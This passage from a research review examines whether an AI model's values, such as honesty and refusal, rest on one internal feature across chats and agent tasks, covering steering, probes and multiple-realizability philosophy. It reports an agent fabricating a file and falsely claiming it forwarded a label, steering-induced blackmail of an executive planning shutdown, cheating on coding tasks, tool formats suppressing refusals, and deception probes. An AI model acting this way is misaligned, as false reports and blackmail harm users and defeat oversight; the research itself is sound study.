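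Pinto also measured how much of the added vector remained at a late layer. In three models, the amount in agent work was 83% to 116% of the amount in chat. Pinto concludes that probes trained on chats will keep working on agents. This doesn't follow, because Pinto added the vector being measured, and the model may not produce the same signal by itself when it receives a harmful request as an agent.

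In the same study, Pinto also removed the refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B's weights, so that the model could no longer write to it. This is more informative about the one-trait claim than adding a vector, because it tests whether the model's ordinary refusals depend on the direction. Refusals fell by about as much in agent work as in chat (T = 0.93, with an interval that includes 1), so they seem to depend on it about equally in both settings, as they should if one feature drives both. The result covers one behaviour in one small model, but it is the most direct evidence so far that a feature found in chat also matters in agent work.

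Researchers can also extract directions from agent work instead of chat. Yap (2026) did this for five traits in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, but the vectors acted largely along a single direction for agency.

### A larger dose or a lower ceiling

A ratio of effects can't explain why steering works differently in agent work. Suppose that steering raises the share of errors a model discloses by

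E(α) = Mα² / (α² + m²)

percentage points. Here α is the steering strength, or dose, M is the largest effect the direction can have, and m is the dose that produces half of it. In chats, M is 80 and m is 4. The table adds two invented agents. One needs twice the dose for the same effect (m = 8). In the other, the dose is as in chat but the largest possible effect is smaller (M = 32).

| Dose | Chat | Agent that needs a larger dose | Agent with a lower maximum |
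|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| 8 | 64 | 40 | 26 |
| 16 | 75 | 64 | 30 |

A researcher who tests only a dose of 4 gets a ratio of 16/40 = 0.4 for both agents. At a dose of 16, the ratio is 0.85 for the agent that needs a larger dose and still 0.4 for the agent with the lower maximum.

If the agent only needs stronger steering, the value could still be one trait, with the same feature counteracted more strongly by something like a tool format that pushes the model to get on with the task. If steering has a lower maximum effect in the agent, some of the agent's silence probably has a cause that the direction doesn't affect, such as a separate habit of filling in report templates. Neither result is conclusive on its own, because a separate habit could also raise the steering strength required, and the maximum effect could be low just because steering starts to garble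 the agent's output.

In a later version of the study, *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto used this argument to criticize the earlier ratio. Pinto tested at least five doses, the largest at least four times the smallest, fitted an S-shaped curve in each setting, and compared the doses at the curves' midpoints. Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B needed a smaller dose as agents than in chat, while Llama-3.1-8B needed a larger one. The full curves suggest that the earlier version used too small a dose of a direction that made Llama refuse harmless requests. Its ratio in that version was only 0.06, which looked like a failure to transfer.

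Pinto also compared 80 pairs of results. In each pair, the agent needed a smaller dose in one case and a larger dose in the other. The ratios in nine pairs were too close to tell apart, so the same ratio can come from opposite changes in the dose a model needs.

The fitted maximum effects agreed between the two settings, but this is weak evidence that the direction can have an equally large effect in both. Steering against refusal can't push the refusal rate below zero, so the curves end at the same floor however many refusals there were to remove. The curves also differed in more than position. The later version discloses that the comparison was flawed because the chat prompts contained an instruction to comply that the agent prompts lacked. Pinto could check this in only one model, where a step that included this difference had no detectable effect.

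### How well a chat direction reads agent inputs

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about the model's own signal in *Tool Specifications Matter*. They took 400 harmful requests for agents and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a harmless version of each with as few changes as possible. They computed a refusal direction from 70% of the pairs, presented as chats, and used it to score the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction distinguished harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.927 in chat inputs and 0.740 in agent inputs.

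As in any transfer matrix, the fair comparison is with a direction made from the new context. A direction made from agent inputs scored 0.834 on agent inputs. About half of the fall from 0.927 to 0.740 therefore occurs because harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart in agent inputs, and the other half is a failure of transfer.

Pan and colleagues then built up the agent input piece by piece in three models, always scoring it with the chat direction.

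| Input | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chat, padded to the length of the agent input | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| With a role description | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| With a role description and tool-use instructions | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Full agent input, tools specified in JSON | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Full agent input, tools described in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
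| Full agent input, JSON with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Length explains little of the drop. The format of the tool specifications matters much more than their meaning, since plain text with the same content restored most of the separation, while nonsense words in JSON left it low. Pinto found no such role for tool descriptions, but that study measured how strongly an added vector acts, using a few simple dummy tools, whereas Pan and colleagues measured how far apart the model's own activations lie. In both studies, a change of format caused most of the drop.

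Moving the probe's threshold would fix this if the new context shifted every score equally, but the shift depends on the request. In Llama, JSON moved harmful requests away from refusal at every layer, while in the later layers it moved harmless requests slightly towards refusal. This brings the two groups closer together, which changing the threshold can't undo.

Llama refused 58% of the harmful requests in chat and 3% as an agent, a far larger change than the one in its activations. A direction made from agent inputs still ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 83% of the time, so the activations contained much of the information needed to refuse, but the model rarely refused. The labels record whether a request is harmful, not whether the model refused it, so despite its name, the direction may capture recognition of harm more than the decision to refuse.

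Pan and colleagues used steering to test the effect of the format. They computed the average change in activations when JSON replaced plain text, then subtracted it from Llama's activations while the model handled harmful requests as an agent.

| Dose | Made the harmful tool call | Refused | Unusable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 4 | 45% | 47.5% | 7.5% |
| 8 | 2.5% | 20% | 77.5% |
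| 12 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The result at a dose of 4 is reasonable evidence that the format helps to suppress refusal, though a comparison with a random direction of the same strength would have been useful. At a dose of 8, harmful calls almost disappeared, but mostly because the model could no longer write a valid call or a sensible refusal. This shows how easy it is to misread a dose-response curve in agents, since someone who counted only harmful calls would report that a larger dose works better.

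### Detecting false reports

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and music apps, includes a case similar to the running example of the overwritten file. The agent has to return a cabinet and forward the email with the return label to a friend, but the attachment turns out to be unreadable. One agent told the user. Another created a text file with the original file's name, sent it, and reported that it had forwarded the printable label. A judge model compared each agent's reports with the record of what the agent had seen and done. Among nine models, the share of runs judged deceptive ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

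The researchers trained a probe to detect outright false claims. On real runs by Gemini models, it had an AUROC of 0.979. They then set its threshold so that a given share of honest turns would raise a false alarm.

| False alarms per honest turn | Deceptive runs detected |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

A probe can rank cases almost perfectly and still miss most lies at a strict threshold, because AUROC averages over all honest cases, while the threshold depends only on the few that score highest. The percentages are also uncertain because there are only 37 deceptive runs. The false-alarm rate is per turn, and runs in the benchmark average 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm could be higher than the table suggests.

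Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on activations from GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller open-weights model, as it read the finished transcripts, rather than on activations from Gemini. The transcripts included the tool results, so GLM could detect that a report contradicted them, much as a human auditor would. The high AUROC shows that a model reading the transcripts can represent the falsehood. It is not evidence about what happened inside Gemini when it wrote the report, or that Gemini has a feature for honesty. The probe's training data also included agent transcripts, so this result does not test transfer from chat.

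*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test. Its probes learned from a broad set of falsehoods, mostly from outside agent work, and still distinguished an agent's steps towards a hidden side task from its honest steps with an AUROC of 0.987.

### Directions drawn from stories

Directions found in text even less like agentic work than chat can still affect how a model acts as an agent. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, each with a character who feels that emotion. They averaged the model's activations for each emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the directions along which emotionally neutral text varies most. This gave them a vector for each emotion, such as "calm",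 "desperate" or "hostile". They do not claim that the model feels anything.

Sofroniew and colleagues first tested the vectors on simple choices by asking the model which of two activities it preferred. They converted its answers into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

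The vectors also changed what the model did as an agent. In one scenario, the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is hiding an affair. According to Crypto India Magazine's *Anthropic Finds ‘Emotion Vectors’ Inside Claude, And They’re Driving Dangerous Behavior*, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs without steering, 72% with steering towards desperation, and none with steering towards calm. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but with strong steering the model exposed the affair to the whole company instead. Someone counting only blackmail attempts would see them fall at the higher strength and might conclude that the vector had stopped working, although the model was still doing harm.

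In coding tasks, steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat more often. The Decoder reports that in some of these runs the written reasoning stayed methodical and showed no trace of emotion, so someone who read only the text would have missed the steering's influence.

This is good evidence that a direction made from third-person fiction can change an agent's behavior in a large model. Kocielnik and colleagues found no such effect on choices in their card game, but an impending shutdown is the kind of situation in which a story would describe a character as desperate.

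The study is much weaker evidence about lasting traits such as values, because these vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current phrase. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors do not, by themselves, track the assistant's emotional state over a conversation. A person in despair may lie while still valuing honesty. Similarly, steering towards desperation could have weakened whatever normally keeps the model from blackmail, or outweighed it without weakening it. It could also have made the model write what a desperate character would do next. Any of these would raise the blackmail rate, so the increase doesn't show which one happened.

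To test a value this way, researchers could use stories about conduct instead of emotions, in which characters admit a mistake or hide it. They would then steer the model with the resulting direction in both the expenses chat and the invoice task, using several steering strengths in each and errors of similar seriousness. They would also have to check the agent's actions, not just its report. If the agent restores the overwritten file from a backup and says so, its behavior has changed more than if it only adds a line under the heading for problems.

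## Can one value word cover several internal features, or several words one?

Suppose a direction made from English chats also makes the model disclose its errors in Swahili and, when it works as an agent, report a file it overwrote. If the same direction also makes the model apologise for correct totals and refuse harmless requests, it may be a direction for caution in general. Its consistency across contexts would then be no evidence for honesty in particular. A test of consistency therefore also needs to check that the direction affects honesty more than it affects neighbouring traits such as caution or politeness.

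Without such a test, researchers may treat several features as one because one word covers them all, or treat one feature as several because they gave it several names.

### Comparing a value with its neighbours

The usual control for steering is a random direction. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) added stricter controls for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Across 109 steering settings, the directions for these behaviours shifted the probability of the target answer by 12.4 percentage points on average. Three kinds of control had almost no effect: random directions of the same length, random directions scaled to disturb unrelated text equally, and directions made from the same examples with the labels shuffled.

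These controls show that the effect depends on the contrast between the two groups of examples. But the groups may differ in several ways, and the controls can't show which difference matters.

*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) compares steering vectors for two rival frameworks, utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Xu and Sun made each vector by subtracting the activations under a neutral instruction from those under an instruction to apply the framework. A judge model then scored answers to moral dilemmas from 0 to 1 for each framework.

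Explicit instructions clearly separated the frameworks, raising the requested framework's score and lowering the other's. The two changes differed by 0.75 to 1 point. The vectors moved both scores in the same way. In the main experiment, applying a framework's own vector instead of its rival's changed its score by less than 1/12 of a point on average. At the highest strength tested in that experiment, the two vectors produced word-for-word identical answers 5% to 33% of the time, depending on the model.

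Xu and Sun split the vectors into a shared part s and a part d that separates them:

v_Kant = s + d and v_utilitarian = s − d

The part d made up only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length, so the cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.84 to 0.90. The shared part had an effect resembling that of an instruction to apply some unnamed ethical framework. A random-direction control can't detect this problem, because a random direction doesn't include that shared part. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, made in much the same way, did separate at a higher strength, so some vectors can pass the test.

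The models separated the two frameworks when instructed to, and steering along d alone at higher strengths recovered a quarter to two fifths of the instructions' effect, so it would be wrong to conclude that they have a single feature for all of ethics. The method had merged the frameworks because both contrasts compared applying a framework with applying none. The evidence is limited, since the main comparison used only 32 situations and two judge models agreed only weakly on the Kantian scores.

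A disclosure direction could have the same flaw. If researchers derive it by contrasting "You are an honest assistant" with a neutral prompt, it may mostly represent a request to be virtuous. They can test this by making a second direction from "You are a kind assistant" and steering the invoice agent with each. If the kindness direction makes the agent report the overwritten file just as often, the honesty direction isn't specific to honesty.

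### Five trait names and one outcome

Yap seems to have found several words for one feature in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. Yap used five steering vectors, meant to control autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference to the user. Yap steered the model with each vector in 50 agent scenarios and took several measurements from the record of tool calls. The table gives the effects in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

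| Vector | Asked the user nothing | Number of other tool calls | Number of turns | Share of calls that ran code or wrote files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk-taking | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

All five vectors made the agent less likely to ask the user anything, even the deference vector, which should have had the opposite effect. Yap concludes that they all mainly affect a single tendency to act independently instead of deferring to the user.

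The first column is a poor measure of that tendency, because an inactive agent asks no questions either. The persistence and risk vectors had the largest effects in that column, but they shortened the runs and added few other tool calls. Yap reports that stronger steering with these two only suppressed activity. The experiment also didn't test random vectors, which might stop the agent from asking questions too.

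The autonomy vector is a more convincing case. It raised other tool calls from 0.3 to 2.1 per run, and 48% of all calls ran code, which the unsteered agent never did. The tool-use vector, applied at a higher strength, instead produced mostly web searches (88% of calls).

The five vectors also had cosine similarities below 0.09 with one another. Most of these comparisons mean little because the vectors come from different layers, but the tool-use and risk vectors come from the same layer and had a similarity of −0.065. The vectors therefore seem to be alike more in their outcome than in their direction. An agent can stop asking questions because it has become more independent or because it has stopped working, and counting its questions doesn't distinguish the two.

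### Three behaviours called sycophancy

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, studied whether one word covers several features. They separated two behaviours that people call sycophancy. One is agreeing with a user's false claim when the model knows the right answer. The other is extravagant praise, such as "You are brilliant". For comparison, they included genuine agreement, where the user's claim is true.

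Their main data were sums and simple facts. In one example, the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. The researchers used only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the prompt didn't include a user's opinion. They wrote the replies themselves so that agreement, truth and praise varied independently. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour from nine datasets.

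In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, but this fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction's similarity to each of them stayed below 0.2 throughout. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

Steering also seemed to separate the behaviours. In Qwen3-30B, steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, and the most affected other behaviour by only 1.0. Praise separated less cleanly in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering changed it by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

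The result for the two kinds of agreement is much weaker than it looks, because the unsteered model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. If the model had only one direction, for agreement in general, adding it would increase agreement only with false claims, and subtracting it would reduce agreement almost exclusively with true ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues added the sycophantic direction and subtracted the genuine one, so a single direction would have produced the same apparent separation.

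A harder test on common misconceptions largely avoids this problem, because both rates could rise or fall. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Steering | Agreed with a false claim | Agreed with a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting rate) | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Towards sycophantic agreement | +2.9 | +0.1 |
| Away from sycophantic agreement | −4.5 | −0.2 |
| Towards genuine agreement | +0.9 | +2.9 |
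| Away from genuine agreement | −0.2 | −0.9 |

The effects are small, but each direction mainly changed its own behaviour, even relative to the starting rates. For example, steering away from sycophantic agreement cut agreement with false claims by 9% and agreement with true claims by 3%. In conversations where a user pressed a false belief over several turns, the sycophantic agreement direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine agreement direction. But the two directions had similar effects on the number of times the model changed its position, raising it by 0.14 and 0.10.

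The evidence that praise is separate from agreement is stronger. A single sycophancy feature active in both behaviours would have appeared in both the praise and agreement directions and made them more similar. Some of the difference may still come from the distinctive words that praise adds to a reply.

Earlier researchers steered "sycophancy" successfully with one vector, but this doesn't show that sycophancy is one feature. A vector made from a mixture of examples can combine separate features, and so can a probe trained on several contexts.

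### One feature at layer 5, two at layer 25

A researcher would report one feature for agreement after studying only layer 5 of Qwen3-30B, but two after studying only layer 25. In Llama 3.3 70B, the directions likewise sorted only 53% of agreeing replies correctly into sycophantic and genuine in early layers, compared with 93% in late layers. The early-layer directions almost never confused agreement with disagreement.

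The drop in similarity need not mean that one agreement feature has split in two. The two kinds of agreement differ in whether the claim is true, so the model could have one feature for agreement and another for truth. Let a be the strength of the agreement feature and t that of the truth feature. The direction for sycophantic agreement is then (a, −t) and the one for genuine agreement is (a, t), so

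cosine = (a² − t²) / (a² + t²)

If a is 1 and t is 0.07, the cosine is 0.99. If a stays at 1 and t grows to 0.93, the cosine falls to 0.07. It falls because the later layers represent more strongly whether the claim is true, while the agreement feature stays the same.

This account can also explain the selective steering. Adding (1, −0.93) pushes the model towards agreement and away from truth. Both pushes make agreement more likely when the user's claim is false, but they nearly cancel when it is true. Sycophantic agreement would then be a combination of two features, neither specific to sycophancy.

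Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed each behaviour's directions from the activations and tried to detect the others. In the later layers, detection fell to chance only for the behaviour whose directions they had removed. The two-feature account also predicts this, because removing (1, −1) leaves (1, 1) intact.

Researchers could test the account by finding a truth direction in plain statements, removing it at layer 25, and measuring the similarity again. If the similarity returned to nearly 1, a single agreement feature would be the better explanation. In the study by Ying and colleagues, truth probes transferred poorly to sycophantic lying, which is some evidence against that explanation unless the probes missed a truth signal that the two settings share.

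Steering one behaviour can change another, and the size of this side effect also depends on the layer. Raj measured it for all 42 ordered pairs of the seven behaviours at seven depths, with the steering strength matched to the size of the activations. The average side effect was 3.6 percentage points at a depth of 42%, but only 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other depths. In three of the four models, the directions also steered their own behaviours best at around that depth, so the side effects may be larger there only because steering is generally stronger. Researchers should therefore compare each side effect with the intended effect at the same layer. Similarity between directions is a poor substitute for this comparison, since its rank correlation with the side effects was only 0.29.

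Picking the best layer separately for each context can make one value look like two. For example, a direction from the English chats at layer 8 may represent "the reply mentions an error", while one from the agent's reports at layer 25 may represent "the reply mentions an error that really happened".

### How finely to divide a behaviour

The number of features researchers find also depends on how many categories they start with. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* divides deception into 16 types, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. The researchers trained a probe for each type in Gemma-2-9B by contrasting an honest instruction with a deceptive one, then tested the probes on ten datasets. A general-purpose probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate data, raised this by 0.032. Picking the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108.

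The second gain is inflated because the researchers picked each winner by its score on the test data, but luck doesn't explain all of it. When they picked the winner on one half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% expected by chance. They also generated new data for each of the 16 types of deception, and the matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of them, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

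The 16 types don't correspond to 16 features. The scores of the 16 probes fell into four clusters, the tightest of which contained evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies. The "counterfeit" probe formed a cluster by itself, although its deceptive instruction (to make up fake sources or evidence) called for nearly the same behaviour as the one for forgery (to fabricate details or evidence).

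The wording of the instructions may explain this better than the type of deception does. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probe performance, and each type had only one pair of instructions, so the study can't separate the effect of a type from the effect of its wording. A similar doubt applies to the two clusters of sycophancy datasets that Mahadik and Skapars found.

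Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by motive instead. They had Gemma-2-9B play three personas in 948 situations involving social pressure: one who wants harmony, one who flatters to gain approval, and one who fears conflict. Probes told the three apart perfectly from layer 14 onwards. The replies were much more alike. A judge model choosing between five conditions (the three personas, a neutral one and a blunt one) was right 57.8% of the time, and recognised only 18.7% of the conflict-avoidant persona's replies.

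Jain and colleagues conclude that the model is conflict-avoidant internally but ingratiating in its replies. In the model's activations, the neutral persona was closest to the conflict-avoidant one 84.7% of the time. In the text of its replies, the neutral persona was closest to the flatterer 54.2% of the time.

This is weak evidence of a hidden motive. The activations come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so they may largely reflect how similar the persona descriptions are. Even the nearest persona may be far away. The neutral persona formed a separate cluster in the activations, and its replies scored 0.35 for sycophancy, compared with 0.87 to 0.94 for the three sycophantic personas.

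Perfect separation also means little when each persona has its own prompt. Jain and colleagues therefore wrote 80 situations without personas, each meant to produce one of the three modes or none. A new probe told the three modes apart with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But each mode had its own kind of situation, such as a distressed friend or an angry opponent, and a probe could detect these instead of the mode. Probes trained on the personas did no better than chance in the new situations at layer 18, with 35% accuracy. At layer 22, accuracy was 45%, and it rose to 82% when the researchers standardised the activations in each set separately. Some of what the probes learned therefore carries over, but it may be the topic of conflict rather than a motive to avoid it, since the conflict-avoidant persona's prompt also mentions backlash and confrontation.

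The three modes also departed from the neutral persona in nearly the same main directions. Of their 50 main directions each, the harmony-seeking and conflict-avoidant modes shared 17 at layer 18 and 37 at layer 34. These two modes therefore looked more alike in the later layers. In the study by Vennemeyer and colleagues, by contrast, what had looked like a single kind of agreement appeared as two separate kinds in the middle layers.

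A probe can separate almost any two datasets, so separation alone is poor evidence of a real division. For example, a probe could easily distinguish disclosures about expenses from disclosures about recipes, but this wouldn't show that the model has two kinds of honesty. A real division should hold when the wording, topic and format change. Researchers can check this by combining every type of behaviour with every wording and topic, then testing whether directions for different types differ more than directions for the same type made from different data. They should also steer the model to both increase and decrease each behaviour, starting from rates of that behaviour that leave room for change, and compare the effects with those of a direction for a neighbouring value.

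Suppose a researcher suspects that admitting a wrong total and admitting damage to a file depend on different features. The researcher would need more than one direction for each, all from the same layer. Two directions for wrong totals could come from expenses and recipes, and two for damaged files from invoices and photographs. If the two damaged-file directions are no more similar to each other than they are to the wrong-total directions, the similarities give no reason to divide disclosure in two.

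## Must the same value have the same internal realisation everywhere?

Even if researchers found that admitting a wrong total and admitting damage to a file depend on different features, they wouldn't know whether the model has one value or two. Since the 1960s, philosophers have argued over the similar question of whether two creatures can be in the same mental state, usually pain, if their brains work differently.

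### Pain in mammals and octopuses

According to the mind-brain identity theory, every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) points out that if pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain, then mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any creatures on other planets that can feel pain must all be in that state whenever they are in pain. He grants that this could be true, since octopuses and mammals evolved nearly identical eyes from different kinds of cells. But the theory covers every mental state, so one counterexample would refute it. Putnam thinks it overwhelmingly probable that some state, such as hunger, has a different physical basis in an octopus than in a mammal.

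Putnam proposes instead that pain is a functional state. A state counts as pain because of how it relates to inputs such as injury, to other states and to behaviour, whatever the creature is made of. Different underlying mechanisms can therefore produce, or "realise", the same psychological state, which philosophers call multiple realizability.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to sciences such as economics. Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, is about monetary exchange. But people pay with strings of shell beads, dollar bills and signed cheques, which have nothing interesting in common physically. Fodor expected the same of psychology, with different neural structures serving the same function "across times or across organisms".

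A language model's English and Swahili chats run on the same weights, so the most relevant form of multiple realizability is the one in which a single system realises the same state in different ways at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* treats this as a more radical version of the thesis. It quotes the philosopher Terence Horgan, who thought one person might realise the same state in different ways even at a single moment.

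Multiple realizability doesn't by itself make four separate disclosure habits one value, though. In Putnam's example, the octopus's state plays the whole role of hunger in the octopus. The model's English habit plays only a small part of the role that honesty is supposed to play, because it responds only to errors in English chats and produces only English disclosures. Depending on what kind of thing a value is, a functionalist could say that the four habits together realise honesty once, or that they are four states with narrower roles.

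### A pattern or an inner cause

On a dispositional view, a value is a pattern in what someone does and would do. Gilbert Ryle, the best-known defender of such views, compared mental dispositions to the brittleness of glass. To call a glass brittle is to say that it would shatter if struck, not to name an event inside it. Eric Schwitzgebel defends a version in which people can partly fit a pattern, so there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether they hold an attitude. If a value is such a pattern, having different mechanisms behind it in different contexts doesn't make it more than one value.

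On the alternative view, a trait is whatever inside the system causes the pattern of behaviour. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a similar disagreement about beliefs and desires in language models. Interpretationists attribute a belief or desire to a system if doing so predicts its behaviour well enough. Representationalists also look for an internal representation that plays the right part in producing the behaviour. Someone who takes the second approach to honesty would count four unrelated causes of honest behaviour as four traits.

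The views also disagree about values that never show in behaviour. Putnam imagined "super-spartans" who feel pain but never express it in their behaviour. If they are possible, pain can't be just a pattern of behaviour. Similarly, a model could have a disclosure feature that a later rule blocks in English chats. The table shows what each view implies about this case.

| What researchers find | Dispositional view | Inner-cause view |
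|---|---|---|
| One feature drives disclosure in every context | One value | One value |
| Four separate habits produce the same pattern of disclosure | One value | Four traits |
| One feature, blocked by a rule in English chats | A value the model has only in part | One value, hidden in English chats |

The super-spartans are a stronger objection for pain than for honesty. Pain is a feeling, and it makes sense to ask whether the feeling could occur without the behaviour. It is much harder to see why a model that always conceals its errors in English should be called honest in English, even if a feature for disclosing them is active. The feature would still matter to a developer, because removing the rule might be enough to restore disclosure.

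### Jade and the problem of generalising

Even someone who holds the dispositional view must predict what the model would do in untested situations, because the pattern includes those situations too. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Kim (1992) accepts for the sake of argument that different physical states realise pain, and argues that this undermines generalisations about pain.

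Kim compares pain to jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different structures. Suppose geologists have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, but then discover that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and none about the colour of nephrite. Similarly, Kim argues, if human experiments show that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety, we shouldn't expect the same of Martians with quite different brains. He concludes that there may be no unified science of pain, only a theory for each kind of structure.

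Kim's worry also applies to the one-trait claim. A developer who has seen the model disclose its errors in a million English chats may have learned only about its habit in English chats. If a separate habit governs agent work, those chats are no better evidence of whether the model will disclose overwriting a file than samples of jadeite are evidence about nephrite.

Kim considers the objection that any group can be split in this way. Emeralds, for example, are either African or non-African, but samples from Africa are still good evidence about the rest. He answers that all emeralds are similar in the respects that matter, whereas jadeite and nephrite aren't. So an internal difference between English and Swahili chats raises the worry only if it affects when the model discloses an error, or how that would change with training.

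Fodor's example suggests another answer. Gresham's law can hold for both beads and banknotes because people's reasons for spending one kind of money and hoarding another don't depend on what the money is made of. Something outside the model could likewise keep its separate habits consistent. If a developer trains the model to the same standard of honesty in chats, questionnaires and agent work, those habits could produce matching behaviour for as long as that training continues. But this explanation gives no reason to expect the behaviour to match in a context the training left out, or after the developer retrains the model on English chats alone.

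Fodor also expected laws about multiply realised states to have exceptions, and thought the underlying mechanisms would explain those exceptions. "This model discloses its errors" could be a useful generalisation with exceptions in, say, very long agent tasks. But such a generalisation may offer little, as Ryle's own example of brittleness shows. The encyclopedia describes Colin Klein's argument that most discoveries about brittle steel don't carry over to brittle glass. Both break when struck, but someone who wants to make them less brittle has to study them separately. A developer whose model had four separate honest habits would likewise have to study each one.

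### One switch for many habits

Retraining experiments give some evidence about whether a model's habits change together. Beckmann and Butlin review work on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model then also gave violent and deceptive advice on other subjects, while copies trained on secure code did not. Later studies found directions for character traits, called persona vectors, along which the model's activations shift during such training. Adding these directions to the activations produces the bad behaviour, and subtracting them suppresses it.

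Beckmann and Butlin argue that training on code can't plausibly have taught the model what malicious medical advice or dinner invitations look like, so the model must already have been able to produce them. On their account, the training moved the model along a "gateway feature", a direction that gives access to all of them. In support, they cite a study in which training on bad medical advice and training on advice about extreme sports shifted models in highly correlated directions.

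If a value has a shared core and local parts, a gateway feature could be the core. Training on insecure code may have had broad effects because it changed such a core. The efforts to shape Claude's character that Lindsey describes often have narrow effects, perhaps because they change only local parts.

The evidence is weaker for honesty than for misconduct in general. The same shift made models violent, deceptive and hostile to people, so the direction seems to represent something much broader than honesty. It may connect honest habits only because a generally malicious model would abandon them all. A developer who wants to improve disclosure without changing anything else would need a more specific shared feature.

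The mechanism is useful evidence whichever view of values is right. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, argue that philosophers have often conflated the claim that psychological states can't be identified with particular physical states with the claim that psychologists can therefore ignore the physical details. McGrath and Russin accept that multiple realizability supports the first claim, but deny that it supports the second.

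A chess pawn can be a piece of plastic, a coconut or an icon on a screen, so no physical property makes something a pawn. Someone who knows the rules learns nothing about strategy from the pieces' shape. But someone working out the rules by watching would get a valuable clue from seeing eight identical pieces in the front row, because they probably move in the same way. Researchers who study a model's honesty are closer to the second person, because they don't have a list of the conditions under which the model discloses errors. An internal feature shared by two contexts would be a clue that those conditions are the same in both.

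### How fine a difference counts

No two English chats produce exactly the same activations. If every difference in activations counted as a different realisation, a value would have a new one in every conversation. The encyclopedia's example of gas temperature is a physical parallel. Indefinitely many arrangements of molecules give a volume of gas the same temperature, and physicists still explain that temperature as the molecules' average kinetic energy.

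William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argue in *Multiple realizability revisited* (1999) that claims of multiple realizability seem plausible largely because philosophers compare mental states coarsely and brain states finely. Philosophers treat hunger in an octopus and in a person as the same state because of a loose resemblance, but treat any small difference between the two brains as a difference in kind. If they compared both at the same level of detail, many supposed examples would disappear. Neuroscientists routinely use results from monkeys to understand human vision, which would be hard to explain if the two brains had nothing relevant in common.

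The same mismatch can easily arise in studies of language models. A researcher might count any mention of an error, in any language, as "honesty", but compare internal directions to two decimal places and conclude that the value has many realisations. If the mechanisms were described as coarsely as the behaviour, they might be alike, since each detects an error and makes disclosure more likely. Measuring the behaviour as finely as the mechanisms might also reveal differences, such as disclosures in Swahili being vaguer or coming later in the chat.

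Lawrence Shapiro's example of corkscrews, also in the encyclopedia, gives a way to choose which differences count. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are the same realisation of a corkscrew, because both metals are rigid enough to pull a cork and nothing else about them matters for the task. Two directions for disclosure could likewise differ only in a component that marks the language and has no effect on whether the model discloses its error.

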